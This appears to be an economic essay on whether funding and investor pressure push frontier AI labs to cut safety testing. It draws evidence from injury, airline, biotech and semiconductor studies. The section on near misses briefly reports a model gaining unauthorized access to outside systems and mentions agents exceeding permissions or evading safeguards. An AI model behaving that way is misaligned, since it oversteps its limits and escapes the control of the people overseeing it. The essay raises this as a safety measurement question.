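
The new policy came 12 days after Anthropic closed its $30 billion funding round. The company was not short of cash, and it gave competition as its reason. That fits the valuation explanation, since a binding promise to stop could have wiped out most of what investors had paid for, but it fits just as well with a sincere belief that the world is no safer if the most careful lab drops out.

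Calvin also objects to Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework", which he considers weaker than the scaling policy. He says it has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei defends this too on grounds of flexibility.

OpenAI loosened its safety policy on 15 April 2025, announcing that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Two weeks earlier, it had announced a $40 billion funding round, most of which it had yet to receive. Google had dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance that February, after its parent company made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. Google also cited global competition for leadership in AI.

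None of these three companies was desperate for cash when it weakened its promises. Each had either just announced a record amount of new funding or was earning more than it could easily spend. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, though, and Google's was more about how AI is used than how it is tested.

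## Do firms under financial pressure become less safe?

A few weakened promises and a year of launch dates from frontier labs are too little data to show whether financial pressure makes companies careless. Other industries have much more data, because American employers have had to record injuries for decades and airline crashes are hard to hide. Economists can therefore check whether accidents become more common when a company is short of cash or under pressure from investors.

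### Companies short of cash

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied injuries at 25,380 American workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, its workplaces had about 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries did not predict later debt, so the accidents probably did not drive companies to borrow.

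Bad management could still explain both the debt and the injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed how much cash some companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, the United States temporarily let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007, credit became scarce, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due soon afterwards. Finally, the price of oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, giving oil companies more money for their other businesses.

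| Event | Measured change in injuries | Projected change if cash flow shifts by 15% of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits | 2.4% fewer | 8.7% fewer |
| Large debts due in the credit crisis | 2.8% more | 11.9% more |
| Doubling of the oil price | 2.2% fewer | 8.4% fewer |

The tax holiday made available cash worth only about 4% of an affected company's assets, so the projections multiply the measured effect by more than three and warrant caution. The tax holiday is still the cleanest of the three tests, because injuries at affected and unaffected workplaces had followed almost identical paths before it. The oil result comes from only 19 companies, and in the credit crisis the two groups' injury rates were already moving differently before credit tightened.

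Lenders can also gain a say in a company's decisions when it breaks a condition of its loan, such as maintaining a minimum level of profit. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces become less safe after such a breach and attributes this to the cost cuts that creditors demand. However, the effects of those demands are hard to separate from the effects of the trouble that caused the breach.

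Airline accidents resemble AI accidents more closely, since they hurt customers and can be catastrophic. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. If an airline's profit margin was 7.6 percentage points higher one year, it had 7.4% fewer accidents the next. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The evidence for this figure is statistically marginal, but the link becomes larger and clearer when Rose compares each airline with itself in other years, so permanent differences in management quality can't be the main explanation.

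The link between financial pressure and poorer safety was strongest at small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the regulator may constrain them more tightly. A lab worth a trillion dollars has similar access to money, but no regulator inspects AI models as closely as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft.

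Phillips and Sertsios (2011), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, find that airlines in financial distress mishandle more bags and run late more often, then improve once they enter bankruptcy. American bankruptcy law lets a company suspend payment of most of its old debts while it keeps operating, so the improvement is consistent with a cash shortage having caused the decline. Poor service can also drive an airline into distress, and Phillips and Sertsios try to correct for this statistically.

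Airlines in financial distress lose more bags and run late more often, even though passengers notice both immediately. These are service failures rather than safety failures, but the finding weakens the objection that a lab in need of revenue will take good care of whatever its customers can see.

Debt also seems to make products less safe. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) finds that companies with more debt or a higher risk of failure have more frequent and more severe product recalls. To test whether debt is the cause, the paper uses two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because companies have some choice over when to announce them. If companies short of cash put off expensive recalls, the true effect on safety is larger than the measured one.

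### Booms can be dangerous too

These results suggest that richer companies are safer, but that depends on where the money comes from, since American metal mines become less safe when metal prices rise. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compares mines' safety records from 1983 to 2015 with the world prices of 16 metals, which a single mine can barely influence. When the price of a mine's metal rises by 1%, its injury rate rises by 0.15% in the next quarter, and inspectors find 0.13% more safety violations. At that rate, doubling the price would raise the injury rate by about 11%.

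A higher metal price brings a mine more cash, which should help pay for safety, but it also makes every lost hour of production more expensive. To separate these effects, Charles and colleagues looked at companies that own mines producing different metals. When the price of silver rises, a gold mine whose owner also has a silver mine may receive some of the extra money, even though its gold is worth no more. For each 1% rise in the price of the metals from its owner's other mines, a mine's injury rate fell by 0.021%. Nobody knows how much of the extra money reached the mine, so this doesn't show that cash has a smaller effect than the value of output.

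The evidence from mines shows why a lab might rush to earn revenue it doesn't need. In the release rule, a boom in demand lowers the value of cash (λ) but raises the monthly revenue from an early release (R). If λ falls from 1.04 to 1 while R rises by 10%, the benefit of releasing early grows by almost 6%, even though the lab has more money. A rapidly growing lab such as Anthropic could feel this pressure even with billions in the bank.

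### Companies with forecasts to meet

Stock analysts forecast companies' quarterly profits, and a company's share price can fall sharply if it misses the forecast even slightly. eBay's share price fell 22% after its profit for the last quarter of 2004 was one cent per share below the forecast, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compares companies that met their earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents with companies that missed it or beat it by more. The first group is the most likely to have strained to reach the forecast. The data cover 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Injury rates were about 12% higher in the first group. In a typical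 workplace there, one worker in 24 had a recorded injury, compared with one in 27 at the other companies.

Injuries at these companies rose when they cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and when each employee produced more. The effect was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries raise insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts, since agencies can reject bidders with poor safety records.

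The main reason for doubt is that companies didn't end up just above their forecasts at random. Working employees harder raises both profits and injuries, so a company that did this for reasons unrelated to its forecast could also land just above it. Companies that narrowly missed their forecasts had probably tried just as hard to meet them, yet they are in the comparison group.

Similar pressure also seems to harm people outside the company. UCLA Anderson Review summarizes a 2022 study by Thomas, Yao and colleagues, who found that American companies released 15% more toxic substances when they were close to their earnings forecasts than when they were far above or below them. Pollution is a better comparison for some AI risks than workplace injuries, because the victims have no contract with the company and can't ask for higher wages.

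*Short-selling pressure and workplace safety* (Qian, Crilly and colleagues, 2023) finds that pressure from short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, increases injuries, by about 10% according to UCLA Anderson Review. *Capital market frictions and human capital investment* (Bai, Lee and Zhang, 2020) uses an experiment in which the SEC, the American stock market regulator, made it easier to short some companies' shares. Injuries rose at those companies, especially where finance was tight and competition strong, so investor pressure may harm safety most at companies that are also short of cash. But researchers have attributed many indirect effects to this experiment, which economists reassess in *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*. When researchers test enough outcomes, some will differ between the affected companies and the others by chance.

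A profit target can matter even when analysts didn't set it. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's goal. The likelihood of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% that profits were above or below the goal. A shortage of cash alone would not explain this pattern, because it should have made accidents most common at the airlines doing worst.

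### More debt, less stock market pressure

A private equity buyout separates debt from stock market pressure. The buyer usually pays largely with borrowed money, which adds to the company's debt, and takes the company off the stock market. If a buyout raised debt by 30% of the company's assets, Cohn and Wardlaw's estimate would predict about 8% more injuries.

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) finds a large and lasting decline in workplace injuries after buyouts of listed American companies. Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the decline at 11% to 15%. Cohn had expected the opposite, according to Buyouts' *Take-privates may make companies safer*.

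In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues found no fall in injuries when private equity firms bought companies that were already private, which suggests that better management doesn't explain the fall at companies bought from the stock market. The results could still reflect which companies the firms chose to buy. The firms also want to sell these companies later, and those with larger falls in injuries were more likely to return to the stock market, so some owners may have improved safety to prepare for a sale.

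Studies that directly compare listed and private companies have reached conflicting results. Gilje and Wittry, in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, find that safety at American coal mines gets much worse under listed owners, mainly in the mines where productivity rises most. Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, find fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones, which they attribute to closer attention from regulators and the media. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones.

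Attention from analysts can also make firms safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang, 2022) finds that companies covered by more analysts have fewer injuries, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety with investors. Investors' attention probably harms safety when it focuses on a profit target and improves it when it extends to accidents. Analysts can do less to improve safety at an AI lab because they can't easily observe its testing.

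### A race for credit

Scientists who study protein structures race each other for credit, with no share price to defend. They deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. The economist Matt Clancy explains that its standard quality measures include how sharply a structure is resolved and how well it fits the experimental data. The records also show when several teams were working on the same protein.

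*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) finds that the most scientifically promising protein structures attract more competition, and that scientists finish them faster but do lower-quality work. It estimates that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

The link between a protein's importance and lower-quality work is weaker among scientists whose jobs give them less reason to care about publishing first. If important proteins were simply harder to study, the link should be just as strong for these scientists. This is good evidence that competition itself lowers quality, though the harm in this case is a less accurate protein structure rather than an accident.

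In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein find that a team beaten in a race for scientific priority receives 21% fewer citations, so the loser still gets most of the reward. A lab could therefore have reason to rush even if second place were worth nearly as much as first.

### Which pressure has the larger effect?

| Pressure | Change in injuries or accidents | Type of evidence |
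|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday frees cash worth 4% of assets | 2.4% fewer injuries | Natural experiment |
| Debt rises by 22% of assets | 5.6% more injuries | Same workplaces in different years |
| Airline's profit margin rises by 7.6 points | 7.4% fewer accidents | Airlines compared over 30 years |
| Price of a mine's own metal doubles | 11% more injuries (projected) | Changes in world prices |
| Company just meets its profit forecast | 12% more injuries | Comparison of companies |
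| Short sellers target the company | 10% more injuries | Natural experiment |
| Buyout takes the company off the stock market | 11–15% fewer injuries | Before and after the buyout |

Investor pressure has larger measured effects, but the cash studies give better evidence of cause and effect. The sizes aren't fully comparable, because barely meeting a forecast is a sign of intense pressure, while the tax holiday was a fairly small windfall. For a change in cash flow of 15% of assets, Cohn and Wardlaw project effects of 8% to 12%, which are close to those of investor pressure. The buyouts are the best direct comparison of the two pressures, and in them the relief from stock market pressure seems to have outweighed the extra debt.

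None of the investor studies tests the full valuation explanation. They show what managers do to meet quarterly profit targets, whereas investors in AI labs mostly reward growth and may care most about who leads in ten years. The race between scientists is closer to this competition for long-term leadership, but the harm it causes can't be compared directly with injuries. The evidence for the cash explanation may be stronger partly because economists can measure cash more easily than hopes of future dominance.

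The effects are also modest. If a lab reacted as these companies did on average, a 1% risk of a ruinous accident would become about 1.1%. But a few companies could have cut safety drastically without changing the average much, and with only a handful of frontier labs, one lab that did the same would matter a great deal.

### Frequent and rare accidents

A company with many accidents can quickly see that it has become less safe. In Cohn and Wardlaw's data, the average company had about 16,700 employees, and about 4% of workers were injured each year. Such a company would have around 690 injuries a year, and a 12% increase would add 83. Chance alone would typically change the total by only about 26, so managers, insurers and regulators could notice the increase within a year.

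A lab that hurries its safety testing may take a long time to find out that it has become less safe. Suppose that each release carries a 1% risk of disaster after full testing and a 2% risk after hurried testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launched 19 flagship models in 13 months. The chance of 19 launches without a disaster is 83% with full testing and 68% with hurried testing. Someone who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely would, after 19 safe launches, see only a 55% chance that the lower one was correct. Managers who had cut the tests might easily conclude from the same record that the tests were unnecessary.

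Airlines fall between factories and AI labs in how many accidents there are to study. Those in Rose's study averaged 1.3 accidents a year each, but only one fatal accident every six years. Even with three decades of data, Rose couldn't show clearly whether profits affected fatal accidents differently at large and small airlines. Earlier researchers, who had fewer years of data, found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents. AI disasters without precedent can't be studied this way, because there are no past cases to count.

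Companies also have less financial reason to prevent rare disasters than ordinary injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, very roughly, that an ordinary injury costs a company $99,000, so preventing injuries partly pays for itself. Serious accidents happen so seldom that managers have trouble proving to investors that prevention is worth the cost. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed the company's decision, under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. One disaster isn't enough to estimate how often such savings lead to accidents, because nobody investigates worn valves that cause no harm.

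Near misses could help labs learn sooner. In the 1980s, American airlines reported 87 hazardous incidents and three accidents per million departures, so researchers had about 29 times as many incidents as accidents to study. AI labs could similarly count the times an agent exceeds its permissions or evades a safeguard. But Rose warns that careful airlines may report more of their incidents, and at the largest airlines, reported incidents rose with profits. If labs were compared by the number of incidents they reported, Anthropic's disclosure that a model had gained unauthorized access to outside systems would make Anthropic look less safe than a lab that never checked for such access.

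## What happened in biotech and semiconductors?

Airlines and mines depend on revenue from customers. Many biotech firms spend investors' money for years before they have anything to sell, which makes them more like Safe Superintelligence. Chipmakers, like frontier labs, commit billions of dollars to capacity before they know how much of it customers will want.

### Small firms with one main drug

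A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first test it on people, usually in three phases. Phase I typically involves fewer than 30 patients and checks whether the drug is safe. Phase II, with up to a few hundred patients, also checks whether it works, and Phase III can involve thousands. After each phase, the company either pays for the next one or drops the drug.

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drugs that listed companies began testing between 1990 and 2002. They compared large, established companies with small ones that had no drug on the market and often only one or two in development. The small companies moved 61% of their drugs into Phase II within two years, compared with 45% for the large ones.

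The small companies' drugs then did worse. Tumors shrank in about 6% of their Phase II patients, compared with 12% of the large companies' patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually approved 8.5% of the drugs that small companies had moved to Phase II within two years, compared with 28.6% of the large companies' drugs.

The difference came mainly from small companies with plenty of money, which here means at least $30 million in cash.

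| Company | Drugs in Phase I | Moved to Phase II within two years | Of those, moved to Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 139 | 45% | 35% |
| Small, with little cash | 55 | 51% | 25% |
| Small, with plenty of cash | 41 | 76% | 3% |

One of the 31 drugs that cash-rich small companies moved to Phase II went on to Phase III in time, compared with seven of 28 at small companies with little cash. If cash made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

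Guedj and Scharfstein blame managers' interests for trials that continue when shareholders would do better to sell the drug. For example, a drug might have a 10% chance of succeeding in Phase II, after which it would be worth $300 million. If the trial costs $23.5 million, going ahead is worth $6.5 million on average, so shareholders would do better to sell the drug today for $10 million. But managers who drop their only drug may lose their jobs and the value of their knowledge of it. If they value those at $5 million, going ahead is worth $11.5 million to them, so they continue. Managers at a large company have less reason to continue because they can move on to the next drug in the pipeline.

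Biotech companies without cash have to persuade outsiders to fund their clinical trials, and outsiders will refuse if a trial looks like a bad investment. Companies that can pay for their own trials don't face this check.

The evidence doesn't suggest that small companies were also making bolder bets that failed more often but earned more when they succeeded. Their drugs were about as novel as the large companies' drugs, and the seven they launched had average first-year sales of $12.7 million, compared with $99.7 million for 17 drugs from large companies. Companies with more cash may have differed in other ways, since the money wasn't distributed at random. But if investors had given more to companies with better drugs, those drugs should have done better in Phase II.

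The richest small companies hurried most here, whereas the cash explanation predicts that the poorest would. A lab whose investors are relying entirely on one approach could behave like a company with a single drug. OpenAI was in a different position when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, because it still had GPT-6 on sale and GPT-6.2 on the way.

### What companies do with a windfall

Extra cash doesn't always go into weak projects. *Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2021) examines how drug companies used an unexpected gain from Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. A 2003 law extended Medicare to prescription drugs that patients take at home, which made existing drugs for older people more profitable.

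The law also made it more attractive to develop new drugs for older people, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix up the effect of extra cash with the effect of new opportunities. To separate them, Krieger and colleagues used differences in how long companies' drug patents had left. For example, two companies might each sell one drug mainly to older people and another to a younger group, with one patent about to expire and the other with years to run. The company whose longer patent covers the drug for older people gets the larger windfall, though both have the same reasons to develop new drugs.

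Companies whose windfall was one standard deviation larger started developing 11% more drugs. Almost all of the increase came from novel drugs, which share few chemical fragments with any earlier drug. The new drugs were for patients of all ages, including children, which suggests that the companies were responding to cash rather than to demand from older people. Listed companies that had held little cash responded strongly, while those with large reserves didn't respond.

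A drug that is one standard deviation more novel is 24% less likely to win approval, but its patents are worth about 10% more. Krieger and colleagues explain the windfall's effect with a version of the model by Bolton, Chen and Wang. Even companies that still had cash had reason to avoid novel drugs if they worried about running short later, and the windfall eased that worry.

*Expected Profits and The Scientific Novelty of Innovation* finds little evidence that the extra demand from the same Medicare program led companies to do scientifically novel research. It measures novelty by a drug's scientific approach, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they are consistent if companies need money they can afford to lose, and not just the prospect of more sales, before they attempt something new.

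Companies that are short of money also abandon drugs. In 2009, the company Marshall Edwards stopped developing its cancer drug phenoxodiol, a decision that *Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation* attributes to financial constraints. Such suspensions are concentrated in early development, when outsiders find it hardest to judge a drug.

The windfall went to companies that already had an approved drug, which may be why they used it better than the cash-rich small companies with cancer drugs. But both groups spent more ambitiously when they had more money. A lab that raises a large sum might likewise attempt a riskier training run whose failure it would otherwise have considered too expensive. Drug companies' choice of projects offers no evidence about whether the lab would also test the resulting model for longer.

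### Start-ups funded in booms

Investors also take bigger risks when money is plentiful. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004, about a fifth of them in biotech and health care. The table compares start-ups funded in quarters when many others also received money with those funded in quarters when few did.

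| | Busy quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at IPO | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the first three years, if the start-up later went public | 6.5 | 5.4 |

Successful start-ups funded in busy quarters were worth nearly twice as much as those funded in quiet ones, which would be surprising if investors had simply become careless. Multiplying the share of start-ups that went public by the average value of those that did gives about $38 million per start-up funded in a busy quarter and $26 million in a quiet one. These figures leave out acquisitions and the extra money that start-ups raised in booms, but they suggest that investors were backing riskier companies and not just worse ones.

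Booms also happen because good ideas appear, so Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked for changes in funding that were unrelated to start-ups. Pension funds and university endowments often decide how much to put into private investment overall, which includes both venture capital and buyout funds, which buy established companies. When buyout funds had raised a lot of money, venture capital funds tended to have more too. The pattern of more failures and bigger successes was even stronger when the researchers used only this part of the variation in funding.

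The same investors, including the most experienced, changed what they funded from one period to the next. The link between busy markets and failure is less than half as strong without the internet bubble years of 1998 to 2000, but it doesn't disappear.

*Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, reviews later work on how booms change the kinds of companies that investors fund, regardless of the opportunities available. Safe Superintelligence, which has billions of dollars and no product, is the kind of company one would expect investors to fund in a boom. This supports the valuation explanation's claim about ambition, that abundant capital lets people try things cautious investors would refuse to fund. But when a start-up in these data fails, most of the people who lose money chose to take the risk.

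### Alliances signed when money is scarce

A small biotech company that can't sell shares may turn to a large drug company, which pays for research in return for rights to the results. *Do equity financing cycles matter?* (Lerner, Shane and Tsai, 2003) examined 200 such agreements from 1980 to 1995. When it was hard to raise money on the stock market, the agreements were more likely to give the large company most of the control, and they were significantly less successful. By one measure, described in the industry book *From Breakthrough to Blockbuster*, agreements from these periods led to an approved drug less often (The Business of Biotechnology).

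Both the state of the market and the small company's own finances mattered. Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, describe how the drug company ALZA lost control of its work in January 1978. It had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned, so its cash would last about two weeks. Its bank credit was nearly used up, and it couldn't sell shares to the public. The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy rescued it and received eight of the eleven board seats, 80% of the votes and the right to block ALZA's other alliances.

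ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, feared in 1991 that a partner would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic was almost out of money. It therefore went public in May, before signing an alliance in December. It kept many important rights, including an equal say in U.S. marketing plans.

Alliances from lean periods may have failed more often because weaker companies signed them. But these agreements were also more likely than others to be renegotiated once markets recovered. *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (Lerner and Tsai, 2000), an earlier version of the study, connects this to a theory in which giving control to the small company would sometimes be better for both sides, but the small company can't afford it when money is scarce. The large company didn't have to reopen a signed contract, so its willingness to do so suggests that the original division of control was poor.

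ALZA's researchers often went around Ciba-Geigy's managers or ignored their instructions, and the two companies ended the alliance in 1981. A frontier lab that ran short of cash might also have to let a large partner decide what it works on and when it releases a model. Depending on the partner, that might make the lab more or less careful. A company with a valuable reputation in other businesses could insist on longer tests, while one that wanted new products for its cloud customers might push for shorter ones.

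### Approval before sale

A drug company can start the next trial early, but it can't sell the drug until the regulator approves it. Of the 31 cancer drugs that cash-rich small companies hurried into Phase II, 30 hadn't reached Phase III three years later. Most of the harm fell on the companies' shareholders and on patients who spent time on treatments that didn't help them and may have caused side effects. If the companies had been free to sell any drug they believed in, many more people would probably have taken these drugs.

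Even drug trials with thousands of patients can miss harms that are rare or take years to appear. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, when a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Tests of AI models can also miss rare or delayed harms.

Frontier labs mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready to release. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 temporarily in 2026, but only after its launch. The same haste that leads to a failed trial in biotech could therefore lead a lab to release a dangerous model to millions of people. Labs also gain more from haste, because they can charge customers from the day of launch, whereas a biotech company that rushes into Phase II earns no sales from it.

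The biotech studies give little support to the idea that companies hurry because they are short of cash. They fit the valuation explanation better, since money from optimistic investors let companies continue weak projects and attempt risky ones. None of the studies shows that investors made a company skip a safety test, and a regulator would have stopped most attempts to do so.

### Why early sales matter in chips

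When a company starts making a new type of chip, many come out defective, and engineers find out why by making more of them. The cost of each chip falls as the total number the company has made grows, a relationship called the learning curve. The table shows a learning rate of 20%, which means that the cost per chip falls by a fifth whenever cumulative output doubles.

| Chips made so far | Cost of one more chip |
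|---|---|
| 1 million | $10.00 |
| 2 million | $8.00 |
| 4 million | $6.40 |
| 8 million | $5.12 |
| 16 million | $4.10 |

A company on this curve can gain by selling below its current cost. Suppose it has made 1 million chips and expects to sell 5 million next quarter at $8.50 each. It can charge either $11 or $9 this quarter. For simplicity, suppose its cost stays at $10 per chip until the quarter ends.

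| | Price of $11 | Price of $9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold this quarter | 1 million | 3 million |
| Profit this quarter | $1 million | −$3 million |
| Cost per chip next quarter | $8.00 | $6.40 |
| Profit next quarter | $2.5 million | $10.5 million |
| Total profit | $3.5 million | $7.5 million |

The economist Michael Spence worked out the general rule in *The Learning Curve and Competition* (1981). If a company values future profits as much as present ones, it should choose its output as if its cost had already fallen to the level it will reach at the end of the product's life. He also showed that a company with an early lead can keep rivals out, because they start with higher costs.

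A shortage of cash has the opposite effect. The low price in the example costs the company $4 million now and earns it $8 million later, so charging it makes sense only if the value of cash (λ) is below 2. A company with λ above 2 would charge $11, sell fewer chips and fall behind. Early volume is easiest for companies whose investors will cover the losses. OpenAI spends about twice what its customers pay, and it can rely on investors to cover the difference only while they remain willing.

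Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured the learning curve for seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992. The learning rate averaged 20%, as in the example. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds smaller effects after accounting for each company's other products. It confirms that companies plan their output to reduce later costs and learn fastest when a chip is new.

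Irwin and Klenow estimate that a company also learns from the chips its rivals make, about a third as much per chip as from its own. Suppose a leader has made 4 million chips and a follower 1 million. The follower's cost would be 56% higher than the leader's without this shared learning, but is only about 22% higher with it. Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of chips usually helped little with the next, so companies had to compete for the lead again every few years.

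If AI worked the same way, a lab that released one model late would lose part of one generation's sales but could catch up in the next, so the cost of delay (g) would be small. But a lead in AI may last longer, because labs use their current models to help develop new ones, which chipmakers couldn't do with memory chips.

### Running out of cash in memory chips

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) holds the data a computer is working on. Different makers' chips are close substitutes, so customers buy mainly on price. A factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. Makers tend to start building when prices are high, so the new factories open at around the same time and prices collapse.

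In the mid-1980s, Japanese DRAM makers kept adding capacity while the market was falling. Intel, which had sold the first commercially successful DRAM chip in 1970, left the business in 1985, as did most other American makers. The American makers accused their Japanese rivals of selling below cost, and a 1986 agreement between the two governments set minimum prices. However, a company may sell below its current cost to move down the learning curve and reduce its future costs, without planning to ruin its competitors.

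The company with the most money can win a price war. Suppose two chipmakers each lose $1 billion a year during a two-year glut, and one has $4 billion in cash while the other has $1.5 billion. The poorer one fails after eighteen months, even if its factories are just as good, and the richer one takes over its customers. A high valuation would let the poorer one sell shares and survive, so investors' belief that a company will succeed can help it succeed.

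Several memory makers did run out of money. Germany's Qimonda filed for insolvency in January 2009 and stopped making chips. Japan's Elpida filed for bankruptcy protection in February 2012 with debts of about $5.5 billion, and America's Micron bought it the next year. South Korea's Hynix survived a similar crisis in 2001 because its creditors swapped much of its debt for shares. Samsung, which also had profits from other products, kept investing through the downturns. By the mid-2010s, Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix (formerly Hynix) made more than 90% of the world's DRAM.

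These companies lost their independence or their place in the market, but they aren't known for selling dangerous chips to survive. Computer makers test the memory they buy and can switch suppliers, so a memory maker has little to gain from poor quality. A maker without cash could no longer afford its next factory. For AI, this fits the earlier result that a shortage of cash makes a company smaller and slower, and it suggests that labs might spend heavily on compute partly to outlast each other.

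### Does rivalry speed up innovation?

From the 1990s, Intel and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) made almost all the processors in personal computers. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) models this market using data on prices, quality and sales, and simulates what Intel would have done without AMD. In the simulation, processors improved 4.2% faster without AMD, but customers were worse off by $12 billion a year because Intel charged more.

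The main reason is that processors last for years. Once most people own a computer, a company without rivals can keep selling chips only if its new ones are good enough to make people upgrade. It also keeps more of the gain from each improvement because no competitor forces its prices down, whereas AMD's presence reduced that gain.

This reason to innovate is weaker or absent for AI labs. Their customers rent models by the month or pay for each use, so they keep paying even if the model doesn't improve, until a rival offers a better one. Competition probably speeds up progress in AI more than it did in processors.

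In Pillai's *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, processors improve when their makers adopt better manufacturing equipment developed by other companies. This is a reason to be careful about crediting either company. Labs similarly depend on new chips from Nvidia and other suppliers, so several labs may speed up together without reacting to each other.

Intel did seem to hurry before a launch when AMD was close, which is different from keeping a higher average pace. In March 2000, AMD launched a one-gigahertz processor two days before Intel did. At the end of July, Intel announced a 1.13-gigahertz Pentium III. Reviewers soon found that it failed on some demanding tasks, and Intel recalled it within a month. Intel made more than $10 billion in profit that year, so the recall fits a race for the lead much better than a shortage of cash, though one recall can't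 show how often rivalry leads to defects.

### The Pentium flaw

Intel had already learned how expensive a defect could be. Its original Pentium processor divided numbers using a table of values, and some entries were missing. Most divisions came out right, but 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

Intel's engineers found the flaw in mid-1994 and planned to correct it in later chips, but didn't tell customers. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, came across it in his research on prime numbers and described it publicly that October. Intel replied that an ordinary spreadsheet user would encounter an error once every 27,000 years, and offered replacements only to people who could show they needed them.

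In December, IBM stopped shipping computers with the flawed Pentium after calculating that some users could see an error every 24 days. Its estimate differed from Intel's because the two companies made different assumptions about how many divisions people do and with which numbers. IBM was also developing a competing processor, so it had a reason to emphasize the problem. Eight days after IBM stopped shipments, Intel agreed to replace any flawed Pentium on request. Intel set aside $475 million for the replacements and its unusable stock.

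That was about 4% of Intel's revenue for 1994. Intel paid because anyone could check for the error by dividing two numbers, everyone knew who had made the chip, and large customers such as IBM could refuse to sell computers that used it. Afterwards, chipmakers put much more effort into proving mathematically that their designs were correct. A company that has to pay for its own defects has a financial reason to prevent them, whether or not it is short of cash.

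The chip industry supports one premise of the valuation explanation, that an early lead can be worth large losses if investors will fund them. It also suggests that companies without cash tend to drop out of a race, and that rich companies still make mistakes when a rival is close. But the comparison with frontier labs is limited, because buyers could test a chip themselves, and a chip that divided numbers incorrectly mostly harmed the computer's buyer.

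If a model helps a criminal attack strangers, the lab may never learn that its product was involved, and the victims have no product to return for a refund. A lab can fix some faults much more cheaply than Intel could, by updating a model on its own servers overnight. That makes it cheaper to release a model first and fix problems later. This approach is reasonable for wrong answers, but a later fix doesn't undo an attack. If a lab has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it also can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

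## Can investors make a lab move faster?

Outside investors in the frontier labs have almost no power to vote out directors who disappoint them, unlike shareholders in an ordinary company. If these investors' hopes speed up releases, the pressure has to reach managers some other way.

### Votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate the right to vote from the right to profits. The table is based on the S-1 that Anthropic filed in October 2026.

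| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, jointly | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

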